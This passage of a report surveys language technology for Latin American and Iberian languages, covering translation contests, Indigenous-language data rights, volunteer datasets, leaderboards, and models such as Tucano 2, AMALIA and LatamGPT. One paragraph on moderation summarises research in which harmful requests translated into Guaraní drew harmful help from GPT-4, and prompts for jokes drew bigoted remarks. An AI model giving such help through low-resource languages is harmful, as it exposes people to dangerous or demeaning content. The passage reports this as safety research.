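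The overall winners, Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), present their system in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*. A model first described each picture in Spanish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then translated the description, using similar sentence pairs and sample captions as a guide. The system's chrF++ scores ranged from 17.6 for Wixárika, a Mexican language, to 25.4 for Nahuatl.

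The Guaraní captions scored 48.2 in practice runs but only 23.1 in the contest. The practice set had 50 captions, and the prompt included 49 of them, so it contained many captions similar to each answer. Dhawan and colleagues warn that this can inflate scores. In other practice runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.1 in Guaraní without any sample captions, while the best score from the OpenAI models tested was 23.6, with four samples.

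### Translators, speech and moderation

Commercial translation systems cover only the larger languages. Google Translate added Quechua, Guaraní and Aymara in 2022, and Nahuatl, Yucatec Maya, Q'eqchi' and Zapotec in 2024. Lucas and colleagues found two translation systems each for Quechua, Guaraní and Aymara, one for Nahuatl, and none for K'iche' or Mapuche. Researchers are trying to cover more languages. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents an open translation system for a language of the Amazon, and cites another project from 2026 that covers 1,600 languages. The AmericasNLP scores show that a system may cover a language and still not produce usable translations.

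Governments have started to use machine translation where mistakes can have serious consequences. In August 2026, Mexico's federal courts presented Balam Traduce, an AI translator for five languages, according to Radio Red's *¡La justicia habla cinco lenguas con “Balam Traduce”!* (2026). Legal text is especially hard to translate. When two native speakers translated press releases from Mexico's Supreme Court into Chatino for the 2023 contest, they had to consult lawyers about terms such as "dismissal" and "jurisprudence". Ebrahimi and colleagues chose press releases because poor translations of laws and rulings could do harm.

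Speech may matter more than text for many speakers. Lucas and colleagues cite an estimate from UNICEF's office in Mexico that one in four speakers of an Indigenous language can't read or write. They found two speech tools for Quechua, one each for Guaraní and Aymara, and no effective transcription for Nahuatl, K'iche' or Mapuche. In 2023, Meta released a speech model for more than 1,100 languages, but trained it largely on readings of the New Testament, which are very different from a conversation at a clinic.

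Peruvian researchers are building tests for ordinary use. The SIMBig conference organised a contest in transcribing the Quechua of Puno, planned for late October 2026 in Arequipa (Lossio-Ventura, 2026, *Call for Participation*). The contest's aims include more open resources and cooperation with Indigenous communities, according to SIMBig's *Shared Task* page.

Word error rate isn't a fair way to compare such results with results for Spanish. A program that leaves out "my" gets one word in three wrong in *en mis casas*, but it gets the only word wrong in the Quechua equivalent, *wasiykunapi*, for an error rate of 100%. Counting wrong characters is fairer.

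Evidence on moderation comes mainly from tests of chatbots' own safeguards. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into several languages and sent them to GPT-4. It gave harmful help in about 16% of cases in Guaraní and about 1% in English. Roughly two thirds of the Guaraní replies were too unclear to classify, so GPT-4's poor Guaraní limited the harm. A model with better Guaraní but no better safeguards could be more dangerous in that language.

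Lucas and colleagues report that models writing in Indigenous languages could be prompted to produce racist, sexist or homophobic remarks 70% of the time when the request was for a joke. They don't give the figure for Spanish, so it is unclear how much of this is due to language. Neither study tested the software that social networks use to remove posts. That software probably works poorly in these languages, because a moderation program that can't recognise Quechua is unlikely to distinguish an insult from a greeting.

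### Why Spanish resources are not enough

A better Spanish chatbot helps Indigenous people who are comfortable in Spanish, but it does little for the 3.3 million Guatemalans with limited Spanish and nothing for anyone who wants to use an Indigenous language at school or in court.

A model can't learn from more Spanish text that the Quechua suffix *-kuna* marks the plural. It can learn facts from that text, such as when a child needs a vaccination, and could explain them in Quechua if it were trained on enough Quechua. Regional models therefore need separate data for each language. LatamGPT began with Spanish and Portuguese, and its developers plan to add Indigenous languages.

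Spanish may not be the best starting point for training. In the 2023 contest, one team built Quechua translation systems from existing Spanish–English and Spanish–Finnish ones, and got its best result from a Spanish–Finnish one. Finnish is unrelated to Quechua, but both build long words by adding many endings. The team also added new Quechua text, so the use of Finnish may explain only part of the result.

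Spanish is most useful as an intermediate language. Nearly all the translated sentences for these languages are paired with Spanish, and the 2026 winners used Spanish as an intermediate step in writing their captions. But this approach requires people who can translate between Spanish and each Indigenous language.

### Who decides how the data are used

Collecting and publishing more text would help models, but speakers may object to how others use it. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Applied to a language, these principles mean that its speakers should benefit from the technology and that the community should decide who may use its recordings and for what. Under the principles, researchers should also account for how they use the data and let the community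 judge what counts as harm.

An ordinary consent form lets a storyteller agree to the use of her own voice, but the story may belong to the whole village. AIthropology Lab's *Una lengua no es un evento* (2026) draws on the Mexican linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil and Indigenous digital activists to defend a collective right to decide whether a language enters an AI model, and on what terms.

Other Indigenous speakers are more worried about being left out. *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* (Saldaña and Méndez, 2026) reports that the Mixtec engineer Moisés Hilario López spoke in Mixtec to Mexico's Congress in September 2026 and proposed living digital archives and AI trained on elders' voices. The two positions are compatible if the community controls the archive.

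The best argument for releasing data openly is that it lets small teams build systems. Dhawan and colleagues could build their Guaraní system because others had published tens of thousands of sentence pairs. Without open data, a university in Asunción may have nothing to work with, while large companies can still pay for private collections.

The main argument against publishing language data openly is that nobody can take the data back. Once a company has trained a model on recordings of a ceremony or of a healer's knowledge of plants, deleting the files won't remove what the model learned, and the company may sell the resulting product to the people who supplied the recordings. Some communities share their data with conditions instead. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media licenses its language data only for uses that benefit Māori people.

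Whether to release Indigenous-language data openly depends on the material. Releasing constitutions, news and textbooks is clearly useful and carries little risk. For elders' recordings and sacred stories, community control is the safer default, because a community can decide to release them later but can't take them back once they are public.

In November 2026, the Mexican company Monarca Lab and Brazil's WideLabs announced that they were training a language model on Indigenous languages of Mexico, which has about 68 of them. El Economista's *Entrenan en México modelo de lenguaje con IA a partir de idiomas* (2026) reports that the developers expect results in a year, but it doesn't name the languages or the source of the training text. WideLabs has already built a model for Brazilian varieties of Portuguese, and public justice institutions use it in apps that guide people to legal services.

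In Colombia, Indigenous peoples and the Instituto Caro y Cuervo, the state language institute, created a public repository of the country's native languages, which Semana's *Consulte el ‘Repositorio de Lenguas Nativas de Colombia’* (2026) presented in June. Such an archive could preserve recordings even if no one trains a model on them, but it needs steady support. By October, members of the institute were worried about the future of its programme for documenting native languages, according to El Espectador's *El Instituto Caro y Cuervo y el futuro incierto de la documentación* (2026).

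## Datasets, leaderboards and models built by universities and volunteers

A state institute supports Colombia's language archive, but much of the open data for Spanish and Portuguese comes from volunteers and from university teams on short grants. Few of these groups can afford to train a large model from scratch, so they write examples, assemble tests and adapt models that richer organisations have released.

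### Volunteers and #Somos600M

The volunteer network SomosNLP holds online hackathons where teams spend a few weeks building datasets or models. SomosNLP (2023) lists 30 models and 13 demonstration programs from that year's event. In 2024, as part of the #Somos600M project, the network instead asked teams to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, because so few existed in Spanish.

Grandury reports that 651 people in 29 countries registered, though 222 of them only wanted to watch the talks. About 46% were in Latin America and 32% in Spain, which has only one in eleven native Spanish speakers. Anyone could join, and 40% rated their own knowledge of language technology as basic.

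Each team chose a topic, such as Peru's constitution or traditional recipes, and had a language model generate examples about it. The teams then reviewed the examples by hand, and a couple asked the wider community to help. The 18 projects produced 2,333,052 examples, most of them in one dataset.

| Source | Examples | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish Medical Corpus (Spain and Chile) | 2,136,490 | 91.6 |
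| WikiHowES, how-to guides (countries mixed) | 113,160 | 4.9 |
| Datasets about one Latin American country | 28,051 | 1.2 |
| Datasets about Spain only | 8,328 | 0.4 |
| All others | 47,023 | 2.0 |

The medical corpus takes up 48.5 megabytes, or about 23 bytes per example. Even if the files are compressed, that is too small for many entries to contain a question and a full answer. The other datasets hold about 197,000 examples, 14 times the number of original Spanish examples Grandury had found before the event, but people wrote those earlier examples themselves.

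Of the 28,051 examples about a single Latin American country, 24,478 concern Colombia's aviation regulations, 2,075 concern Peruvian law and 1,498 concern Guaraní culture in Paraguay. One narrow subject makes Colombia look well covered, as founding dates do in SimpleQA. No dataset has Guatemala, Honduras, Bolivia, Ecuador or Cuba among its main countries.

Volunteers also corrected machine translations of English benchmarks. A group of 61 people corrected 60% of ARC Challenge, a school science test, but only 15% of the much larger MMLU, and a tenth of the participants did most of the work. In a separate international project, 37 people checked all 500 translated prompts, making Spanish the first language completed. Volunteers seem able to complete a few hundred items, but a test with 14,000 questions, like MMLU, probably needs paid staff.

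More recent events have focused on culture. Grandury and Galvan-Sosa describe a hackathon to collect people's preferences between model answers on cultural topics. Participants had an illustrated guide, took a quiz and reviewed one another's work. SomosNLP also has a page for tracking collective progress on a Spanish version of BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge. Another of its hackathons supplied some of the stereotypes in LACES.

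Better records of where data come from would help as much as more data. Grandury and Galvan-Sosa found that 60% of the Spanish datasets they reviewed had no country label and another 30% came from Spain. The remaining tenth or so had a Latin American label, mainly Mexico or Uruguay. Without labels, nobody can tell whether a dataset leaves out Honduras, for example. They also found that half of the multicultural data campaigns they surveyed gave no information about the contributors' backgrounds. Their own work includes extending the Spanish part of INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge, from two countries to 17.

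### What La Leaderboard measures

SomosNLP opened La Leaderboard, its public ranking of models, in September 2024 with datasets mostly donated by 13 research groups. A dataset qualified only if at least one native speaker had written, labelled or revised it. Grandury and colleagues preferred material originally written in the language being tested, but also tasks that exist in several languages, so that they could compare scores. The second preference favours translations, because translating a task is the easiest way to get it in four languages.

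| Language | Datasets | Labelled original | Human translation | Corrected machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Catalan | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Basque | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Galician | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The paper wrongly labels four of the Spanish datasets "original". The Spanish versions of PAWS-X, XNLI and XQuAD are translations from English, and the paper classes their Catalan versions as translations. The Spanish CrowS-Pairs is an adaptation of the American collection of stereotypes. With these four reclassified, 12 of the 22 Spanish datasets are original, and the share of original datasets across the whole leaderboard falls from 55% to 48%.

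Two thirds of the leaderboard's 66 datasets test Catalan, Basque or Galician, which are languages of Spain. Grandury and colleagues estimate that less than a quarter of the Spanish-language datasets come from Latin America, which means at most five. The legal test consists of 119 questions from exams for Spain's legal profession, so a model could do well on it without knowing any Mexican law.

This imbalance arose largely because Spain's government and the European Union had paid for large language-data projects in Spain's official languages, and the centres that ran them donated the results. In February 2025, the Chilean university entrance exam, two Uruguayan datasets and several tests in Indigenous languages were still on the waiting list. By October, SomosNLP had not yet added Latin American benchmarks or reported separate results for each variety.

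The first results covered 50 models that anyone can download. Most were fairly small, and none came from Latin America. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest Spanish average of the leading models, at 64.1, and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 61.7. Salamandra-7B, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built with Spain's languages in mind, scored 52.2 after about 600,000 hours of processor time.

Specialised training helped more in Basque. Salamandra was the second-best model at answering Basque questions, and Latxa, a Llama model with continued pretraining in Basque, was among the best at reasoning. This would make sense if general models are already trained on enough Spanish to handle ordinary tasks but too little Basque. By the same logic, extra text in Quechua or Guaraní should help models more than the same amount of general Spanish.

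### IberBench

IberBench, which José Ángel González and colleagues released in 2025, takes more of its material from research contests. It combines 101 datasets in 22 kinds of task, including detecting insults and judging whether a customer is satisfied. It covers Latin American varieties of Spanish as well as Spain's. The team tested 23 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models did worse on tasks that businesses need than on basic language tasks. On some tasks they did little better than guessing, and on others they scored lower than the specialised systems entered in the original contests.

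Contests are a practical source of data for IberBench because organisers produce new labelled data every year and often record the country. But the data reflect what the organisers chose to study, often social media posts, so a model could do well on them and still write a poor letter to a Peruvian tax office.

A different benchmark, IberoBench, is easy to confuse with it. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) describes IberoBench, by Baucells and colleagues, as having 62 tasks in Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Basque and Galician, including professional translations of an English science test.

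### Early models for Spanish and Portuguese

The first widely used models for the region's main languages came from small teams in 2020. José Cañete and colleagues at the University of Chile released BETO, the first pretrained language model for Spanish, and Fábio Souza and colleagues in Brazil released BERTimbau for Portuguese. Both follow the design of Google's BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Such models are good at sorting and labelling text but can't hold a conversation. They are still useful for preparing data. In 2026, Corrêa and colleagues built one of their filters for educational text on BERTimbau.

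### Tucano 2

Tucano 2, released in March 2026, is a family of small Portuguese-language models from the University of Bonn. Corrêa and colleagues published the data, code and training records as well as the models. German federal and state ministries paid for the work.

The team trained one model, with 670 million parameters, from scratch on 408 billion tokens, about 63% of them Portuguese. They made the other three, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3.7 billion parameters, by continuing to pretrain Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese. That equals less than 0.3% of the amount of text Alibaba had already used to train those models.

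Before this extra training, the team replaced Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,000 tokens with their own Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, and the Qwen3 models had no lists for the new tokens. To create them, the team used a program that started from the model the new vocabulary came from. It approximated each new token's list in that model as a weighted mix of the lists for tokens that both vocabularies share, then applied the same weights to Qwen3's lists for those shared tokens. The smaller vocabulary saves memory and splits Portuguese text into fewer tokens.

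| Stage | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Generating artificial training text | 14,400 |
| Continued pretraining of three models | 2,326 |
| Experiments with data | 1,600 |
| Testing | 1,000 |
| Training the small model from scratch | 873 |
| Fine-tuning | 530 |
| Total | 20,729 |

The total is roughly the energy two American homes use in a year. It excludes cooling, some data processing, and the far larger amount of energy Alibaba had used for Qwen3. Generating 9.3 billion tokens of Portuguese with existing models used the most energy of any step.

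The team rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, which let them combine tests with different numbers of answer options. They divided the tests into an easy set, mostly choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, and a hard set. The hard set includes three Brazilian exams (the national school-leaving exam, university entrance exams and the bar exam), MMLU and a reading test.

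| Model before fine-tuning | Easy set | Hard set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2, 3.7 billion, from Qwen3 | 57.4 | 61.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.5 | 63.2 | 57.9 |
| Tucano 2, 1.5 billion, from Qwen3 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 40.9 | 48.0 | 44.5 |
| Tucano 2, 0.5 billion, from Qwen3 | 39.9 | 30.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 26.4 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| Tucano 2, 0.6 billion, from scratch | 40.3 | 1.0 | 20.6 |

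Each adapted model has a higher average than the Qwen3 model it came from, and the largest also outscores Qwen2.5-7B, which has almost twice as many parameters. But all of the improvement is on the easy set, and the adapted models scored slightly lower on the hard set at every size. The extra Portuguese made them better at predicting how a Portuguese passage continues, but there is no sign that it improved their knowledge of the material in Brazilian exams. One reason may be that older Qwen models generated 30% to 40% of the extra text and could only supply information about Brazil that they had already learned.

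The model trained from scratch did hardly better than guessing on the hard set. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that a model needs more than 660 billion tokens before it starts to improve on such exams. Training on that much text is beyond most university budgets, so they adapted Qwen3.

### Brazilian models and a contested average

Several Brazilian teams have also adapted foreign models.

| Model | Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Added training text |
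|---|---|---|---|
| Curió | TinyLlama, Meta's Llama 2 | 1 and 7 | 150 billion tokens |
| GAIA | Google's Gemma 3 | 4 | 13 billion tokens |
| Amadeus-Verbo | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 | undisclosed |
| Jurema | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 7 | artificial questions and answers on Brazilian law |

A centre at the Federal University of Goiás and its partners developed GAIA, and the companies NeuralMind and Escavador developed Jurema. The company Maritaca AI sells access to its Sabiá models but keeps the recent ones closed. Corrêa and colleagues tested GAIA and Jurema against the chat version of Tucano 2.

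| Chat model | Knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions | Coding | Published average | Average of the three areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2, 3.7 billion | 56.2 | 41.7 | 47.6 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| Jurema, 7 billion | 50.7 | 47.0 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.3 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 51.4 | 69.4 |
| GAIA, 4 billion | 45.0 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

Tucano 2 has the highest published average because seven of the nine tests in that average measure knowledge and reasoning. If the three areas count equally, as in the last column, Tucano 2 comes last and Qwen3 is far ahead. The right weighting depends on the use. A school that wants a program to answer exam questions might choose Tucano 2, while an office that needs letters in a fixed format would do better with Qwen3 or GAIA.

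Qwen3's knowledge scores may also be too low. Its chat version solved only 40% of a set of school maths problems in Portuguese, compared with 54% for Tucano 2. In Simplício and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3 model twice as large solved 78% of another Portuguese version of the problems. The difference in size may not explain such a large gap, so the test settings may have lowered the smaller model's score.

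Curió shows that choosing text carefully can matter more than collecting a lot of it. Its makers trained a second version of the 7-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens of educational and scientific text. In the Tucano team's tests, this version averaged 45.7, against 42.8 for the one trained on 150 billion tokens. The gain came from the hard set, and the version trained on more text still did slightly better on the easy set.

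### AMALIA and European Portuguese

The Portuguese universities that built AMALIA began with EuroLLM-9B, a publicly funded model for European languages, and changed the last phase of its pretraining. That phase included 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's web archive, about 5% of its text. Excluding EuroLLM's earlier training, AMALIA's training took a total of about 26,000 hours of processor time, less than 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-8B. Portugal paid for the project from its share of the European Union's recovery fund.

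| Model | Writes European Portuguese when told to (0–100) | Chooses Portugal's word by default (%) | Portuguese school exams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA-9B | 95.9 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 70.5 | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3 | 21.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 28.6 | 82.8 |

AMALIA is the best of these models at writing European Portuguese, but Gemma and Qwen3 do much better on material taught in Portuguese schools. The test in the second column has only 70 sentences, so AMALIA's lead over EuroLLM there could be due to chance, but its lead over Gemma is too large for that.

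Gemma's results suggest that part of the problem is which variety a model uses when none is specified. By default, Gemma usually uses the Brazilian word, but it writes European Portuguese fairly consistently when instructed to. A company in Lisbon could therefore get most of the benefit by adding one sentence to its instructions. This doesn't work with every model, since Qwen3 kept writing Brazilian Portuguese even when instructed not to. It may also work less well for a variety with little text, such as Honduran Spanish.

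### Use and upkeep

It is hard to tell how many people use these resources. La Leaderboard had more than 15,000 visits in its first five months, but a visit doesn't show that anyone chose or changed a model because of it. Downloads are a weak measure too, because one team's automated tests can download the same model many times.

There is little public evidence that large developers have adopted the region's open datasets, partly because these companies rarely disclose what they train on. The multilingual scores that Anthropic and OpenAI publish come from translated versions of MMLU, so La Leaderboard has not become a standard test for them. Small teams do reuse one another's work. For instance, the project behind LatamGPT gave La Leaderboard its Chilean exam, and Tucano 2's corpus builds on datasets that others had already cleaned.

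Upkeep often depends on a few people or a single grant. María Grandury coordinated La Leaderboard without pay for six months before the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid began to support her work. The recovery fund that paid for AMALIA and many of the Catalan and Basque datasets ends in 2026. If nobody maintains a leaderboard, its software stops working with new models and its ranking soon lists only old ones. A dataset needs less maintenance, but someone still has to correct errors and answer questions about its licence.

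LANLP, a networking symposium on Latin American language technology, aims to bring together SomosNLP, AmericasNLP and the main Spanish and Portuguese research communities. Closer cooperation could spread the work among them. It set its meeting for May 2026 in Palma de Mallorca, which is convenient for the Spanish groups but expensive to reach from La Paz or Tegucigalpa.

### Whether small projects last

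Models quickly become outdated. The first Tucano models matched or beat multilingual models of similar size when they came out, but Corrêa and colleagues write that keeping up with newer multilingual models such as Qwen3 has become increasingly difficult. Their 670-million-parameter model overtook the largest of the first series, which had 2.4 billion parameters, while using 7% of the energy. If the next general model from Google or Alibaba writes better Portuguese and knows more about Brazil, few users will have reason to keep an older adapted one.

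Adapted models are still useful even when a rival scores higher. Researchers can inspect Tucano 2's training data but not Qwen3's. A hospital can also run a small open model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, although this is true of any model with public weights, including Qwen3.

Datasets and tests stay useful longer than models because they don't depend on any one model. Portugal's archive text can be used to train AMALIA's successor, and a Chilean exam can test models that don't exist yet. Public tests do lose some value over time, since their questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores. The original questions in TELEIA, a Spanish-language test in La Leaderboard, are kept private for this reason.

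Given this record, a small team with one grant will probably have a more lasting effect by collecting well-labelled text and questions from a country that has little such data than by training another general-purpose model. The best argument for training a model anyway is that it teaches people in the region how to do it. A model built in Latin America would do more to teach them than Tucano 2, which did little because its team trained it in Germany.

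## LatamGPT, the regional language model

LatamGPT is the largest project so far to build a language model in Latin America. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, started it in October 2023 and coordinates partners across the region. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, presented the model on 10 February 2026. On 1 June, CENIA released the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so that developers could download and adapt the model. Rivero notes that LatamGPT is meant as a base for other people's applications, not as a chatbot for the general public.

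### From Llama to LatamGPT

The team built LatamGPT by continuing the pretraining of an existing model, the approach that also produced most of Tucano 2 and AMALIA. It started from Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. According to the model card, the summary published with the model on Hugging Face, LatamGPT's regional corpus has about 297 billion tokens, or 2% of the amount Meta had used. The team then fine-tuned the model on example requests and answers.

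Omar Florez, who led the pretraining, argues in his conference slides *Latam GPT* (2026) that Latin American names and dialect words are so rare in general web text that a model learns little about them. The team therefore collected and generated text in which they are more common. The plan was to train on 240 billion tokens of mixed text, then on 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and questions with answers. The slides also list a stage after fine-tuning in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model card for version 1.0 doesn't mention that stage, so the team probably didn't use it for the released model.

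Florez estimates the computing needed for continued pretraining with a standard formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²³

The slides give a training time of six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips and a cost of about $360,000. The time is implausible, because finishing in six days would require each chip to perform 1,900 trillion operations per second, about twice its maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses. At 40% of that maximum, a common rate in practice, the run would take about four weeks. The cost is plausible for a four-week run, at about $4 per chip per hour, but over six days the rate would be almost $20.

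Florez estimates that training from scratch would cost $1.2 million, but that assumes only 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama. Matching Meta's total would take 50 times as much computing as LatamGPT's continued pretraining, or about $18 million at the same rate.

LatamGPT also inherits some of Llama's drawbacks. It appears to have kept Llama's vocabulary, which has a high token premium for Spanish. Its size also makes it hard for small institutions to run. Its 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes of memory, so a school or town hall would need several data-centre chips or a cloud service. Gemma 4 31B needs less than half as much memory.

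### Text that institutions agreed to share

LatamGPT's team asked universities, libraries, ministries and foundations to contribute text, whereas most developers gather it from the web without asking the people who wrote it. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*. The report is not a neutral source on the project, because its coordinators included CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, and chief executive, Rodrigo Durán.

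The team asked for text "door to door", starting with CENIA's existing contacts, such as Vía Libre in Argentina, the research centre INFOTEC in Mexico and the council of Chilean university rectors. It had hoped for 100 gigabytes and received more than 900, or about 200 billion tokens. Much of this text had never been on the public web, so other models are unlikely to have been trained on it. The team removed personal data, duplicates and offensive content.

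If all 200 billion tokens went into training, they made up about two thirds of the corpus. The rest could have come from later agreements, the web or model-generated text. Only a full description of the corpus would show how much of it the team had permission to use.

The agreements reduced legal risk but limited the amount of text. Patricia Díaz, a lawyer whose organisation Datysoc advises the project, told Soto and colleagues that copyright law in the region is uncertain and has few exceptions that help with training. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), an article on the index's next edition, reports that most countries have no specific rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to the index, this makes local training more expensive, and LatamGPT is an example of a project whose scale depended on agreements.

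The corpus covers 20 countries, including Puerto Rico, and subjects from food and mythology to economics and medicine. The model card doesn't give each country's share. If Mexico and Chile supplied most of the text, Honduras, though included, could be as poorly represented in the corpus as it is on the web.

The project promised on its card to release a data catalogue, the corpus and a technical report "soon", but none of them appears to be public yet. It has released smaller resources, including a filtered collection of Spanish web text from 2024. The team filtered this collection with the same grading method as GigaVerbo-v2, using Llama 3.1 70B to grade 550,000 pages, so the filter may also have removed useful local text.

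Published budgets for LatamGPT differ because they cover different things. Rivero reports initial funding of $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, the region's development bank. Soto and colleagues put the total close to $3 million, mostly from CENIA's own resources. They don't break down the total, but it probably includes staff time and other costs besides computing.

The model is free to download and use commercially under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. The licence requires the names of derived models to start with "Llama", so the release is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

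### Errors in common accounts

CENIA and its partners collected LatamGPT's data and directed its training, but Meta had already done most of the computing when it trained Llama. Soto and colleagues write that some of the project's own computing took place on Amazon's servers in the United States. News reports have nevertheless often called the model "built entirely in the region", a phrase that comes from the project's Hugging Face page.

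The University of Tarapacá's $10 million computing centre in northern Chile was still under construction when the first version of LatamGPT was trained, and was intended for later versions, according to Soto and colleagues. Some accounts nevertheless describe the centre as the place where LatamGPT was made.

Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes a model with around 50 billion parameters, but the released version has 70 billion. It also mentions a corpus in more than 1,500 languages, while the model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported. The corpus includes material about Indigenous peoples, but according to the card, performance is limited outside those three languages, so version 1.0 can't be expected to work well in Quechua or Nahuatl.

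Another common figure, eight terabytes of text, is the amount the team gathered. The 297 billion tokens it used take up only about 1.2 terabytes, at roughly four characters per token. Rivero's statement that the eight terabytes came from 2.6 million documents is doubtful, because the average document would then be about 1,500 pages long.

### Independent test scores

CENIA published the weights without benchmark scores. Vladimir Araujo, a language technology researcher, then tested the model independently and published the results in two blog posts. The first, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, states that the comparison was with the Llama model CENIA had started from. The second, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, corrects this, explaining that the comparison was with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the version Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

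| Test, in Spanish | Questions | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional knowledge) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (understanding emotions) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
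| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | not valid | 52.0 |

Gemma scored below chance on HeadQA, and Araujo set that result aside as a testing error. Araujo also switched off the reasoning mode of Gemma and Qwen, which might have scored even higher with it on.

LatamGPT scored higher than Llama on both regional tests, but only one of the differences is reliable. The margin of error for a difference between two models is roughly

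margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' shares of right answers and n is the number of questions.

| Test | LatamGPT's lead over Llama (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Trueque | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| HeadQA | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| MGSM | −10.0 | 6.4 |
| MMLU-ProX | −15.7 | 1.3 |

The lead on CHOCLO is small but too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. On Trueque, LatamGPT leads by 13 answers out of 500. The formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, which usually makes the margin of error too wide. Even allowing for this, a lead of 13 would be convincing only if the two models' results differed on no more than about 44 questions. Araujo doesn't report how many they differed on, but two models fine-tuned by different teams would probably differ on more than that.

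Gemma, a newer and smaller model with no special regional training, scored 12.8 points higher than LatamGPT on Trueque, one of the project's own regional tests. This lead is well outside the margin of error.

### How much regional knowledge LatamGPT gained

Both regional tests come from the LatamGPT project. To make CHOCLO, the team took well-known people, places and things connected with Latin America from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and used a program to turn the facts into questions. For example, a record that the poet Gabriela Mistral was born in the town of Vicuña can become the question "Where was Gabriela Mistral born?" For Trueque, the team spent six months collecting questions that Latin American users typed into a chat, then selected and cleaned them. According to Florez's slides, there are about 2,000 questions and answers. The trial version that Araujo used contains 500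 of them, which people reviewed.

The methods may explain why the two tests rank the models differently. CHOCLO is good at measuring whether a model remembers many separate facts, including ones few people would ask about. Trueque is closer to ordinary use, but the people who tried the project's chat may not be typical of the region's chatbot users.

A machine-generated test can also be less informative than its size suggests, because models tend to get questions about the same kind of fact right or wrong together, as with the founding dates of Colombian towns in SimpleQA. If CHOCLO's questions came in groups of ten that a model got either all right or all wrong, the margin of error would rise from 0.4 to 1.3 points. LatamGPT's 1.9-point lead would fall within the margin only if the groups contained at least about 21 questions, so the lead is fairly secure. It also appears at every difficulty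 level, from 2.7 points on easy questions to 1.3 on hard ones.

The lead is less certain to carry over to an independent team's test. CENIA's choice of subjects shaped both the training text and CHOCLO, and some of CHOCLO's facts may appear almost word for word in the corpus. Nobody outside the project can check this until the corpus is public.

The scores are also somewhat uncertain because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each answer matched the official one, and a stricter or more lenient judge would change the totals. It used the same instructions for all four models, so their scores are comparable. Araujo ran each test only once, except for Gemma's HeadQA test, which he repeated.

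Araujo attributes LatamGPT's lead over Gemma and Qwen on CHOCLO to the regional corpus, arguing that the facts tested were never in the newer models' training data. But LatamGPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, and Llama, which had no regional corpus, beat Gemma by 6.3, so at most about a quarter of LatamGPT's lead over Gemma can come from CENIA's work. The rest is more likely due to Llama's size, since larger models generally retain more rare facts.

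The corpus may still have taught the model things that CHOCLO doesn't measure. Wikidata contains mostly facts already on the web, while the partners contributed unpublished material such as congressional records and library holdings. A test written from those documents would more fairly measure what LatamGPT alone has learned. It would have to use documents left out of the training text, or ask questions that the model couldn't answer by repeating memorised sentences.

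### Whether the model forgot what Llama knew

LatamGPT's 15.7-point deficit on MMLU-ProX is much larger than its gain on CHOCLO. Araujo thinks the most likely cause of the deficit is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities when it learns something new.

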